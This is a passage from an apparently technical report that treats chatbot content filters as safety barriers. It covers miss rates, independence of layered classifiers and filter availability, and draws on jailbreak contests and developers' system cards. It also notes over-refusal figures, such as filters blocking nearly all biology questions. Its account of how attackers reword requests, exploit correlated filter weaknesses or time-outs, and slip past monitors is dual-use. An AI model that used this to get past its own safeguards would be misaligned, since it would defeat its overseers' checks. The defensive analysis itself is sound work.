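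"Self-evolving" most naturally refers only to components that keep learning in service. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it may also cover models that stop learning before they leave the factory, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training. On that reading, most components that use machine learning would need outside assessment. Intertek sells such assessments and so has an interest in the wider reading, but its argument about unpredictability is sound, since a person detector that has stopped learning can still miss somebody in an unusual posture.

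The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps machinery makers from facing two sets of rules, the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will be in the Machinery Regulation alone. The European Commission has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act, while the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full.

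The Omnibus also redefines "safety component" as a part of a product or an AI system that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. This has little effect on a public chatbot's filter, although the definition, read literally, could include it. Public chatbots fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for safety components, which apply to products under certain EU product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and to critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the electricity supply.

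### DNV's advice to the Norwegian regulator

Havtil commissioned the report from Markussen and colleagues at the certification company DNV. They expect AI to spread quickly through the industry, first in documents, program code and advice to operators, and later in control functions such as lifting and drilling. They do not expect it in dedicated safety functions in the near future.

Their reason is partly the burden of proof that comes with a SIL and partly the small benefit of using AI. Safety functions in the petroleum industry have fairly simple logic, such as closing a valve when pressure passes a limit, so the added complexity of AI is hard to justify. Markussen and colleagues can imagine one exception in the longer term, in which AI would supplement a person by triggering a safety function that only a person can trigger today.

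Control functions have much weaker requirements because independent barriers are meant to catch their failures. These weaker requirements limit how much reliability an analyst may assume. For a control function without a SIL, the standards require analysts to assume that a dangerous undetected fault occurs more than once in ten years.

DNV therefore advises judging AI together with the system around it. The most important factor is whether something independent of the AI's software can detect an unsafe condition, whatever caused it. Markussen and colleagues expect the lack of such detection to limit where companies can use AI safely. They also warn that an AI system may give different results when engineers repeat the same test, which makes it harder to qualify the system (show that it is fit for its intended use).

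### A conventional safety function around the AI

Both DNV and the standards committees favour designs in which ordinary engineering limits what the AI can do. TR 5469 describes a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup when the AI's behaviour looks unsafe, and a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI's commands within fixed limits. It also covers redundant AI components that vote, but with these the safety function still depends on machine learning.

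Suppose a learned controller sets how fast the gasoline tank fills. The tank's automatic trip has its own level sensor, so it works the same way whether the controller fails because of an error in reading a delivery schedule, a cyberattack or something strange it learned from its data. Engineers can test the trip and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) without knowing how the controller works.

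In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make a general argument for this design. If the AI itself must be safe, developers have to restrict it and lose some of the performance that made it attractive. They also need insight into its inner workings, because testing alone cannot give enough assurance for a safety-critical function. If a conventional safety function already prevents accidents, the AI doesn't become safety-critical, and its mistakes mainly affect reliability.

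One proposal for a plant that already has an independent safety function is to keep the old controller alongside the AI. A monitor decides in every control cycle which of the two controls the plant. The safety argument then only needs to show, in addition, that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. The AI could even continue learning in service.

The argument holds for the tank, except that the spill rate also depends on how often the learned controller overfills it. If the controller overfills the tank twice a year and the trip has a PFD of 0.01, the tank spills 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. If a new version of the controller overfills it 20 times a year, the tank spills once in five years, even though the trip's PFD is unchanged. The controller's mistakes are therefore a safety problem as well as a reliability problem, because the trip can fail. Winther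 and Fredriksen's monitor helps because it can return control to the old controller before the trip has to act. In TR 5469's terms, the learned controller is at level C because it can affect the demand rate, and it would be at level D only if it could not.

### When the harm is in the text

A conventional safety function of this kind needs a measurable quantity, a limit that separates safe from unsafe values, and a safe state to go to. The chatbot has a safe state, because the software can withhold a reply, but it lacks the other two. No instrument measures the harmfulness of a text, and the same paragraph about a toxic compound could help a poisoner or a factory's safety officer.

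The obvious conventional substitute is a list of forbidden words. Engineers can read the list and test exactly what it does, but it detects particular words rather than dangerous requests, so a user can avoid it with a paraphrase or another language, and it would block many chemistry students. Alternatively, the developer could let the chatbot send only answers that staff have approved in advance. That would be a real safety cage, and perhaps a good design for a pharmacy's dosage advice. But TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make an AI component behave like the limiter, and a chatbot restricted to approved answers would lose most of the value of its language model.

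Winther and Fredriksen also consider systems without an independent safety function, where a monitor and the old controller must provide safety together. The developer then has to show that three claims hold. These claims apply to the chatbot if the filter is the monitor and a fixed refusal message takes the place of the old controller. First, the refusal message must be safe, which it usually is. Second, neither the model nor the filter may prevent the message from working, which careful software design can probably ensure. Third, the monitor must detect every departure from the safe range in time, and a filter that misses 50 demands a day fails this requirement.

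Winther and Fredriksen limit their argument to physical systems, so the chatbot is not a counterexample. But a developer cannot use the argument to claim that adding a learned filter means the main model is no longer safety-critical. The filter is now the safety-critical AI. This is still an improvement, because the filter has only one task and the developer can test it separately, but the developer now has to provide the safety proof for the filter instead of the main model.

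Conventional limits work when a language model can cause harm by taking actions. If the chatbot could also order chemicals, ordinary software could cap the amount, restrict the suppliers and require a second person's approval. An analyst should look for these paths to harm first, because their barriers need no learned component.

### Rules for filters on general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against deliberate attacks. Linklaters, a law firm, notes that the Omnibus leaves such duties in place. These duties apply to the model and set no failure rate for a filter.

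The closest thing to a filter requirement is a prohibition in the European Union's Omnibus that applies from 2 December 2026. A provider may not market an AI system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, list refusal training, safe prompt design, runtime guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

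Neither rule sets a maximum miss rate, a test of independence or anything comparable to a safety integrity level (SIL). The list in the recitals mixes complete barriers with measures that only influence the model. The prohibition does not cover the hypothetical chatbot's weapons instructions.

The prohibition is stricter than the engineering standards on misuse. Providers must account for foreseeable attempts to get around their safeguards and must correct misuse that they observe or others report. The draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis, but precautions against those acts are outside its scope. A SIL therefore gives a failure rate for demands that arise in the course of operation, whereas many demands on the chatbot's filter come from people trying to make it fail.

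## Effectiveness: how much risk a classifier removes

Neither the functional safety standards nor the EU's laws set a miss rate for a chatbot's filter, so the developer has to justify any risk reduction it claims for the filter with test results. The hypothetical filter's 5% miss rate gives a risk reduction factor of 20. The 49,995 daily false alarms don't affect this factor, but they limit how low the developer can set the threshold, since only 1.9% of flags are correct at the current setting.

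The 5% miss rate is hard to verify. Nobody counts misses in service, because the software can't distinguish a harmful reply that it passes from a harmless one. The developer has to estimate the rate beforehand, on a set of known demands.

### From test results to a claim

The developer collects harmful replies that the model produced, sends each one through the barrier and counts how many would reach the user. The count excludes requests that the model refuses.

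The test has to cover the whole barrier, including the software that blocks replies, because the classifier's scores don't show whether flagged replies were actually blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a contest in which Anthropic paid outsiders to get past its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One participant seemed to have defeated the filters completely, but the cause was a deployment error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply.

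A small test gives only a loose upper limit on a classifier's true miss rate. One miss in 20 demands and ten misses in 200 both give an observed rate of 5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 22% for the first test and roughly 8% for the second.

The arithmetic is simplest when the filter misses nothing. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent demands is (1 − p)^n. The developer needs enough demands to push that chance below 5%:

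0.9^29 = 0.047

0.99^299 = 0.0495

A test of 29 demands without a miss supports a miss rate of at most 10%, which is the tenfold convention, and 299 demands without a miss support a rate of at most 1%. A filter that actually missed 10% of demands would pass the 29-demand test less than one time in 20. If the filter misses one demand during the test, the developer needs 46 demands in total for the 10% claim and 473 for the 1% claim.

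These numbers are valid only if the test demands are independent draws from the demands the filter will meet in service. Twenty-nine rewordings of the same question are closer to one trial than to 29. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related caution about tests of the model's own behaviour: the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### One average for unlike demands

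The main objection to crediting a classifier starts from this assumption. It runs as follows:

1. Under the CCPS/EI rule, a prevention barrier must be able to stop the threat completely.
2. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) describes how often a barrier with that ability is out of order.
3. A relief valve fails mostly at random, so the same PFD applies to every demand.
4. A classifier misses the same kind of input every time, so its chance of failure depends on the demand.
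5. Therefore a classifier's average miss rate is not a PFD, and it may not describe the next demand.

The requirement to stop the threat completely is the easiest to meet, because the software withholds the whole reply when the filter flags it. The requirement can't mean that a barrier never fails, since every barrier with a PFD above zero sometimes lets a threat through.

Distinguishing a classifier's limited ability from a malfunction is more difficult. Johnson and colleagues separate a barrier's inherent strength, which is its effectiveness when it fully meets its design, from its condition at a particular time. They compare inherent strength to the number of holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, and condition to the size of the holes, which grow as the barrier degrades. A stuck relief valve is in poor condition and a technician can repair it, but a classifier that misses a certain phrasing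 may be in perfect condition and have missed that phrasing since it was first deployed.

A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and corrosion or dirt can make it stick on any pressure surge. But like a classifier, it can also fail consistently on certain inputs. If the valve is too small for the largest surge, it will fail on every surge of that size. Engineers therefore calculate the valve's capacity separately before they quote a PFD. A classifier's developer has no equivalent calculation, because nobody can list the inputs that the classifier handles correctly.

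This matters more when the filter's miss rate differs widely between kinds of demand. Suppose 900 of the chatbot's 1,000 daily demands come in forms that were common in the training data, and the filter misses 9 of them (1%). The other 100 come in unfamiliar forms, and the filter misses 41 of them (41%). The overall miss rate is 5%. If the mix changes to 500 of each, the filter misses 5 and 205. Its overall miss rate rises to 21% and its risk reduction factor falls from 20 to less than 5, although the filter hasn't changed.

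In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against borrowing failure rates from engineering. An analyst can calculate how often a power network fails from the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts like these. They add that an AI system may change over time and fail in new ways. This concern fits the general-purpose systems they write about better than a filter with fixed parameters. But a filter has no component failure rates either, so its developer can only test it as a whole. They recommend estimating likelihood in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, which is nearly as precise as layer of protection analysis.

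### Model error as part of the failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose counting a machine learning model's errors as random failures, within the same PFD budget as hardware failures, rather than treating them as negligible, as assessors do with ordinary software faults. Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, regard machine learning models as statistical models, whose behaviour engineers can predict only statistically. SIL 1 allows a PFD of up to 0.1, so they give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI.

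Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value. The values in each group follow a normal distribution, and the system learns the mean and spread of both groups from samples. Finite samples give uncertain estimates, so Braband and Schäbe insert the least favourable values within the confidence bounds and calculate the probability α of a dangerous misclassification. They then add 2γ, to allow for the chance that the bounds themselves are wrong:

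α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05

The chatbot's filter would have difficulty qualifying under this accounting, because an observed miss rate of 5% uses up the AI's whole share and leaves nothing for uncertainty about the estimate. A developer might instead aim to show a miss rate of at most 2.5% at 97.5% confidence, so that the bound and the chance that it is wrong add up to 0.05. That takes 146 demands without a miss, compared with 29 for the plain tenfold claim.

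The proposal answers part of the objection. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same input can still fail at random if its inputs arrive at random. The water curtain in Manton and colleagues' example always fails in the same winds, but an engineer can state the chance that it will fail on the next leak if weather records show how often those winds blow. A classifier's average miss rate is just as meaningful when someone knows how common each kind of demand is and the mix stays stable.

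Braband and Schäbe write that if a model misclassifies one point, it will misclassify a whole set of points around it. They therefore want either perfect classification of the training data or an error probability that the developer can calculate well, with important errors weighted more heavily. The data must also represent the environment in which the system will work. They call their example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. They leave a problem with just two measured values per object as an open research challenge, and that problem is far simpler than classifying text.

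A good service record could in principle replace the statistical model. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists this "proven in use" approach alongside measuring the rate of dangerous failures. But the chatbot's filter fails twice an hour, and Braband and Schäbe put the minimum for SIL 1 at 3 million failure-free hours (about 340 years for a single system).

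The comparison with the weather doesn't hold for the chatbot, because people who look for a filter's gaps make demands unlike those in the test set. The figure in the budget therefore doesn't apply to their demands. Braband and Schäbe's approach seems reasonable for an obstacle detector on a railway, where hardly anyone is trying to cause a miss, but for a public chatbot it covers only some of the users.

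An analyst can record this by splitting the threat into separate paths. One path covers users who simply ask for the instructions, where the measured rate is a fair basis for credit. Another covers users who search for gaps, where only tests by people who did the same justify credit. Ordinary demands may need splitting too. In the example with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar demands, the filter reduces risk by a factor of 100 on the familiar path but only 2.4 on the unfamiliar one, where it is too weak to count as a protection layer.

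A miss rate should be reported with a description of the test set. Johnson and colleagues advise against numerical scores for barriers, partly because people game them. A miss rate is a measurement rather than a score, but a developer can still improve it by filling the test with requests that are easy to catch.

### What the developers' figures support

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot about their filters, but only some of their figures are miss rates that an analyst could use as a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The most common problem is that the denominator includes attempts the model would have refused anyway. Those attempts are not demands on the filter, so counting them makes it look more effective than it is.

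Sharma and colleagues report enough information to correct for this. They tested an improved pair of input and output classifiers on 5,681 attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information, disguised in ways the developers had kept out of the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. Only attempts that would succeed without the classifiers count as demands on them, so the miss rate is below 5/86, or 5.8%, and the risk reduction factor is above 17. On this test, the results support a claim of tenfold risk reduction.

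All 5,681 attempts, however, aimed at the same ten questions. In the earlier contest, which used ten other questions, only four of the submitted reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. If misses cluster by question like this, the test is closer to ten trials than to thousands, and even ten trials without a miss would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 26%.

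OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has the clearest raw counts. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke forbidden images, had a model judge each result ten times, and checked which of the violating images its filters would have caught. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules. The prompt and image filters together caught 658 of these, missing 3.9%. That cuts violating images by a factor of 25, which supports a claim of tenfold risk reduction on those prompts. The image filter alone caught 598, a factor of just under 8, so the tenfold claim depends on combining the filters, which raises the question of whether they fail independently.

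In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the same two filters caught 406 of 464 violating images. They missed 12.5%, so they cut the number of violating images by a factor of 8, which is too little to support a claim of tenfold reduction. OpenAI still reports almost the same share of safe outputs in both modes, 99.1% and 99.2%, because the thinking model produced fewer violating images before filtering. Mistaking 99.2% for the filters' catch rate would suggest that they reduce violating images by a factor of about 120.

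Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is easy to misread in a similar way. The two products share the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the additional safety classifiers. On harmful single requests without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence that the classifiers cut risk by a factor of 33. Mythos 5 scored 97.09% without them. The classifiers made no visible difference, probably because they target a few subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, while the test covered 16 policy areas.

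The same document has a better test of the cybersecurity filters, which flagged 407 of 410 attempts to attack known software flaws. That is a miss rate of 0.7%, but the attempts can't be treated as independent because they were ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, all in one component of the Chrome browser. If each flaw counts as one trial, at least one of the 41 trials included a miss. That is too few trials to support a claim of tenfold risk reduction, which needs 46 when there is one miss. The filters also took 27 turns on average to respond, so an analyst has to consider how much harmful work an attacker could finish by then.

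Some published figures measure how hard it is to find a gap in a classifier, rather than how often the classifier misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that hired testers found one serious gap in about 198,000 attempts on a newer Anthropic system. A gap counted as serious if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The count leaves out lesser successes, and someone who has found a gap can use it again. By contrast, Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get single cybersecurity questions past Fable 5's filters, though its testers had not yet completed long tasks reliably.

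Cunningham and colleagues also tested a low-compute classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. Attacks succeeded in about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges. The miss rate again depends on how many would have succeeded without the classifier. If that share was 14%, as in a sample of attempts from Sharma and colleagues' contest, the miss rate would be 10% and the classifier would only just qualify.

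An analyst also cannot recover a miss rate from an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public tests. A classifier that scores 82.9% could miss anywhere from 0% to 29% of harmful items.

The table sets these results beside the published costs. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

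| Filter and test | Miss rate on its own demands | Effect on ordinary traffic | Computing cost | Tenfold claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, improved classifiers | Below 5.8% | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% on top of the model's own | Yes, as an average over ten questions |
| Cunningham and colleagues, production system | – | 0.05% flagged | 3.5% of an earlier filter system's | Not from a discovery rate |
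| OpenAI, Images 2.0, standard mode | 3.9% | – | – | Yes, for both filters together |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0, thinking mode | 12.5% | – | – | No |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cybersecurity filters | 0.7% of attempts | – | – | Only if the attempts are independent |

A developer can use a classifier with a low miss rate only if it raises few enough false alarms. The prototype in Sharma and colleagues' contest refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any public chatbot. At the other extreme, if the invented filter flagged only 0.05% of its 10 million daily messages and still caught 950 demands, 19% of its flags would be correct instead of 1.9%.

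A false alarm rate depends on the sample as much as a miss rate does. Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless test requests without a system prompt and 0.49% on claude.ai. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8% of Artificial Analysis's benchmark tasks to a weaker model, mostly science questions, and that Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A false alarm is less disruptive when a weaker model takes over the flagged request, because the user still gets an answer, so a developer can set a lower threshold for flagging requests.

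Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related handovers by about 85%. The paper gives no miss rate, saying only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content. The retrained classifier would need a new test before it could replace the original as a credited barrier in a bow tie.

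## Independence: when two filters count as one

Many developers check the user's message as well as the model's reply. Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot adds an input filter that misses 10% of demands. The path now has two filters, with risk reduction factors of 10 and 20, which multiply to 200. The CCPS/EI rule allows this multiplication only if each filter is independent of both the threat and the other filter.

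### Can the threat disable the filter?

Suppose the tank's control system relies on a level gauge that has stuck at half full. The tank overflows, and an alarm connected to the same gauge does not sound. The alarm gets no credit on this path, but it could still get credit on another, such as one where an operator sends a delivery to the wrong tank.

The chatbot's threat is a user, who writes the text that the input filter checks. Any detector has to respond to something the threat changes, so this alone doesn't disqualify the filter, but the user can also change the filter's score without making the request less dangerous. If the user rewords a request for a poison recipe, it may score low and still produce the recipe, whereas gasoline at the rim of a tank can't make a working sensor report a lower level. The output filter is less vulnerable because it checks text written by the model, although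 the user can influence that text too.

A filter that reads only text is therefore never fully independent of a user who is trying to get past it, but it is independent of users who simply ask, because they don't word their requests with the filter in mind. This is another reason to keep the two groups on separate paths.

### Two filters and 1,000 demands

The developer tests both filters on the same 1,000 demands, with blocking switched off so that each filter scores every one.

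| | Output filter flags | Output filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter flags | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Input filter misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

In this test, the output filter misses 5% of all demands but 30% of the 100 that the input filter lets through, so 30 reach the user. If the misses were independent, only 5 would. The pair's risk reduction factor is 1,000/30, or about 33, so an analyst who assumes independence and writes 200 on the bow tie overstates the protection sixfold.

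The share of demands that both filters miss is their joint miss rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if the misses are independent. In the example ρ is 0.38, a moderate-sounding correlation that removes most of the benefit expected from multiplying the miss rates.

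Without a joint test, the analyst knows only that the pair misses no more of these demands than the better filter does. The output filter misses 50, so separate test results support a factor of 20 for the pair, the same as for the output filter alone.

### Why different filters miss the same demands

Two filters can have no parts in common and still overlap, because some demands are hard for any filter. In the earlier example with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar demands, the output filter missed 9 and 41. Suppose the input filter misses 28 and 72. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the expected number of joint misses is:

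900 × (28/900) × (9/900) + 100 × (72/100) × (41/100) = 0.3 + 29.5 ≈ 30

Nearly all of them are unfamiliar demands. For those, the two filters together reduce risk by a factor of only 3.4.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar effect when they tested seven safeguards around a small open model. When they excluded the strongest safeguard, a separate classifier, controlling for how readily the unprotected model complied with each harmful request removed 71% of the correlation between the others. The figure was 34% for a second model that refused more readily.

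A developer can't make hard requests easy, but can avoid giving both filters the same weaknesses. The following checklist covers the main ones.

| Shared feature | What to ask | How it can defeat both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Did both filters start from the same pretrained model? | Both inherit its blind spots |
| Training data | Did both learn from the same examples? | A kind of request missing from the examples is new to both |
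| Labelling policy | Did one guide define "harmful" for both? | Both pass whatever the guide leaves out |
| Vendor | Did one company build both, or does one vendor resell the other's model? | Both have the same design errors and receive the same faulty update |
| Servers | Do both run on the same machines or cloud service? | One outage stops both |
| Configuration | Does one file or switch control both? | One wrong entry disables both |
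| Text under the threat's control | Does the user write or shape the text that both read? | One disguise may get past both |

Filters built on the same base model may miss the same attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and found that two built on the same base model gave in to nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.98). When the bases were trained separately, the correlation fell to 0.81, even with the same training data. The study tested the models' own refusals, but many filters are also language models.

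Filters from different vendors may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so two good filters may be less independent than two poor ones.

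In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers label how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, almost the same as in the chatbot example. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli calculated that the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The tasks didn't test detection of harmful content, so the figures don't transfer directly to filters, but they make independence a poor default assumption.

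A shared labelling policy is the hardest dependency to detect by testing. If the labelling guide leaves out a kind of harm, both filters let it through, and these misses count as correct on a test set labelled with the same guide. Someone who did not write the guide should therefore label at least part of the test set.

Shared servers and configuration matter even if the filters never miss the same text. Suppose one faulty setting disables both filters for 1% of the time while the chatbot keeps answering. With otherwise independent misses, the number of demands that reach the user rises from 5 in 1,000 to about 15:

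1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 15

The factor falls from 200 to 67. A crash that stops both the chatbot and its filters is less serious, because the chatbot then sends no replies.

### A model that checks itself

A developer can save the cost of a separate classifier by using the chatbot's own model to check its draft reply. The safeguard then depends on the model it is meant to check, as a safety system prompt does. If a disguised request causes the model to misclassify a weapons question as ordinary chemistry, it may well misclassify the answer too. Drafting and checking share the same base model, training data and vendor, and usually the same servers.

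The check may still help, because the model reads a finished answer instead of a request and may recognise what it missed before. But the developer has to measure how many harmful replies the check catches, and the analyst should not assume that its errors are independent of those that produced the replies. A filter trained from the chatbot's own base model raises much the same doubt, even if it has a different name and runs elsewhere.

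### Overrides and detection outside the AI system

Operators of industrial AI often rely on a person who can take over. Markussen and colleagues warn that a manual override is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. This is true whatever caused the unsafe condition. A button that stops the chatbot has the same weakness if it works only through the server that runs the chatbot.

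An override also needs a trigger, so it depends on the independent detection that Markussen and colleagues call for. An AI system may raise no alarm in a situation its training didn't cover. One remedy they suggest is to compare its results with those of a different technology. They add that watching process measurements may not be enough, because bad data can mislead the software and the operator at the same time.

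For the chatbot, reviewers who see only flagged messages therefore don't count as a separate barrier, because they rely on the classifier for detection. Reports from outsiders and random checks of unflagged replies don't depend on the classifier, but they usually come after the instructions have reached the user, too late to prevent the top event. They are more useful for finding what both filters miss.

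### Measuring the joint miss rate

Ordinary service records can't supply the joint miss rate. When the input filter blocks a request, the model writes no reply, so the output filter has nothing to score. The developer instead needs a test in which the filters record their scores without blocking:

1. Collect harmful requests that the model answers, together with its replies.
2. Run both filters on every request and reply, at the thresholds used in service.
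3. Count the cases that neither filter flags, and divide by the total.

The uncertainty is the same as for a single filter. If 30 of 1,000 independent demands get past both filters, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 4%, which supports a factor of 25 rather than 33. To claim a factor of 200, a developer needs 598 independent demands with no joint misses.

Such a count covers a fixed set of demands, but someone searching for gaps adapts to the whole system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time, 47% of the harmful requests succeeded against all six, compared with 57% when they attacked the six as a single system. The separate results therefore made the combination look safer than it was. On the path for users who search for gaps, the developer has to let testers attack the filters in their final arrangement.

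### When to draw one barrier

Johnson and colleagues faced a similar choice in their CCPS/EI example of a pressure vessel, where too much pressure threatens to release the contents. A control system regulates the pressure, and an alarm warns an operator if it rises too far. They count these as two barriers only if the analyst can demonstrate that they are independent, for instance because each has its own instrumentation loop (a sensor and the connections that carry its signal). The path has five barriers if the two are independent and four if they are not.

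An analyst can start with the same test used for other barriers. If one failure, such as that of a shared switch, could plausibly disable both filters, they belong in one box on the diagram. Learned filters on separate equipment can still misjudge the same text, so the analyst also has to use the joint miss rate to check that they don't before counting them as two.

CCPS excludes any "significant" common mode of failure but doesn't say how much overlap between two classifiers is significant. The tenfold convention offers a workable limit. Two protection layers are each credited with at least a tenfold reduction, or 100-fold together, so the pair should let through no more than 10 of 1,000 demands. The chatbot's filters let through 30. The analyst should draw them as one barrier, "input and output filters", with the measured PFD of 0.03. Manton and colleagues recommend such grouping because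 managers who see two boxes expect the second barrier to hold when the first fails.

How the software connects the filters also matters. In a cascade, a cheap first classifier scans everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one, which decides whether to block. Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic cascade whose second stage received about 10% of traffic, and a later version in which it received 5.5%. The second stage can never catch what the first stage misses. If the chatbot's two filters worked this way at their present thresholds, a demand would get through whenever either filter missed it:

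100 + 50 − 30 = 120

The factor would drop from 33 to 8, below the tenfold convention. Developers avoid this by setting the first threshold low enough to pass nearly every demand to the next stage. They can set it that low because a false alarm at the first stage doesn't block anyone. The cascade counts as one barrier wherever they set the threshold.

### How much a second filter adds

Two overlapping filters are usually still better than one. The chatbot's output filter alone lets 50 harmful replies through each day, and adding the input filter reduces this to 30. OpenAI's counts for its image generator show a larger gain on real filters. In standard mode, adding the prompt filter to the image filter cut misses by a factor of about 3. That reduction is well worth having, but it is too small for the prompt filter to count as a second protection layer.

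Weak safeguards may add much less. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs that excluded their strongest classifier, and every pair let through at least as many harmful requests as its better member did alone. All six weaker safeguards together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them. The full set of seven also refused 83% of a sample of harmless prompts, while the unprotected model refused 8%. Similarly, if the chatbot's input filter has a false alarm rate of 0.5% and flags different messages from the output filter, it blocks about 50,000 more harmless messages a day to stop 20 more harmful replies.

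The gain from adding a second filter depends on how differently it works from the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends research into safety techniques whose failures have little correlation with those of the leading ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining two separate classifiers of different sizes brought only a modest improvement over either alone. Combining the better of the two with a probe, a low-compute classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, reduced successful attacks substantially more. They held every arrangement to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, so the improvement did not come from blocking more harmless ones.

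The probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The checklist can't replace a joint test, because by the checklist the probe looks like a poor choice for independence: it was trained on the same examples as the separate classifiers, and it depends on the main model's computation. That dependence also means that a developer who replaces the main model has to train a new probe and measure the joint miss rate again.

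## Availability: filters that fail open, are switched off or were never deployed

The developer of the invented chatbot measured the output filter's 5% miss rate with the filter running. In service, the filter may crash or time out while the chatbot keeps answering. Someone may have switched it off, or set it to label harmful replies without blocking them. It may also never have covered the product, language or interface a user chooses. In each case, harmful replies get through regardless of the filter's test results.

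### Adding unfiltered traffic to the calculation

A harmful reply reaches the user either because the filter wasn't there to stop it or because the filter checked it and missed it. If u is the share of demands that go unfiltered and m is the miss rate on the rest, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is:

PFD = u + (1 − u) × m

Suppose 2% of demands go unfiltered. For the output filter alone, this gives:

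0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069

The filter now fails on 69 of 1,000 demands instead of 50, so its risk reduction factor falls from 20 to about 14. The same gap reduces the factor by a larger proportion when the filter is better. With a miss rate of 1%, the factor would fall from 100 to about 34, and even with no misses it could not exceed 50. A developer with a good filter may therefore gain more from fixing time-outs than from retraining.

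The chatbot's filter still meets the tenfold convention as long as u, the share of demands that go unfiltered, is at most 5.3%. If demands arrived evenly, the filter could be out for about 19 days a year, but they probably don't. A classifier runs on a limited number of servers, so when traffic is heavy, replies queue up and more of them miss the deadline for a score. Harmful requests probably rise with the rest of the traffic. If the filter is out for 2% of the day, about 29 minutes, and demands arrive at three times the average rate during those minutes, 6% of demands go unfiltered. The PFD rises to 0.107, and the filter no longer qualifies as a protection layer.

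Counting unfiltered messages instead of minutes corrects for busy periods but not for differences between messages. A long, elaborately disguised request may take longer to score than a question about the weather, and a user who notices this can lengthen requests on purpose. The unfiltered share of demands could then be well above the unfiltered share of all messages.

### When the filter runs out of time

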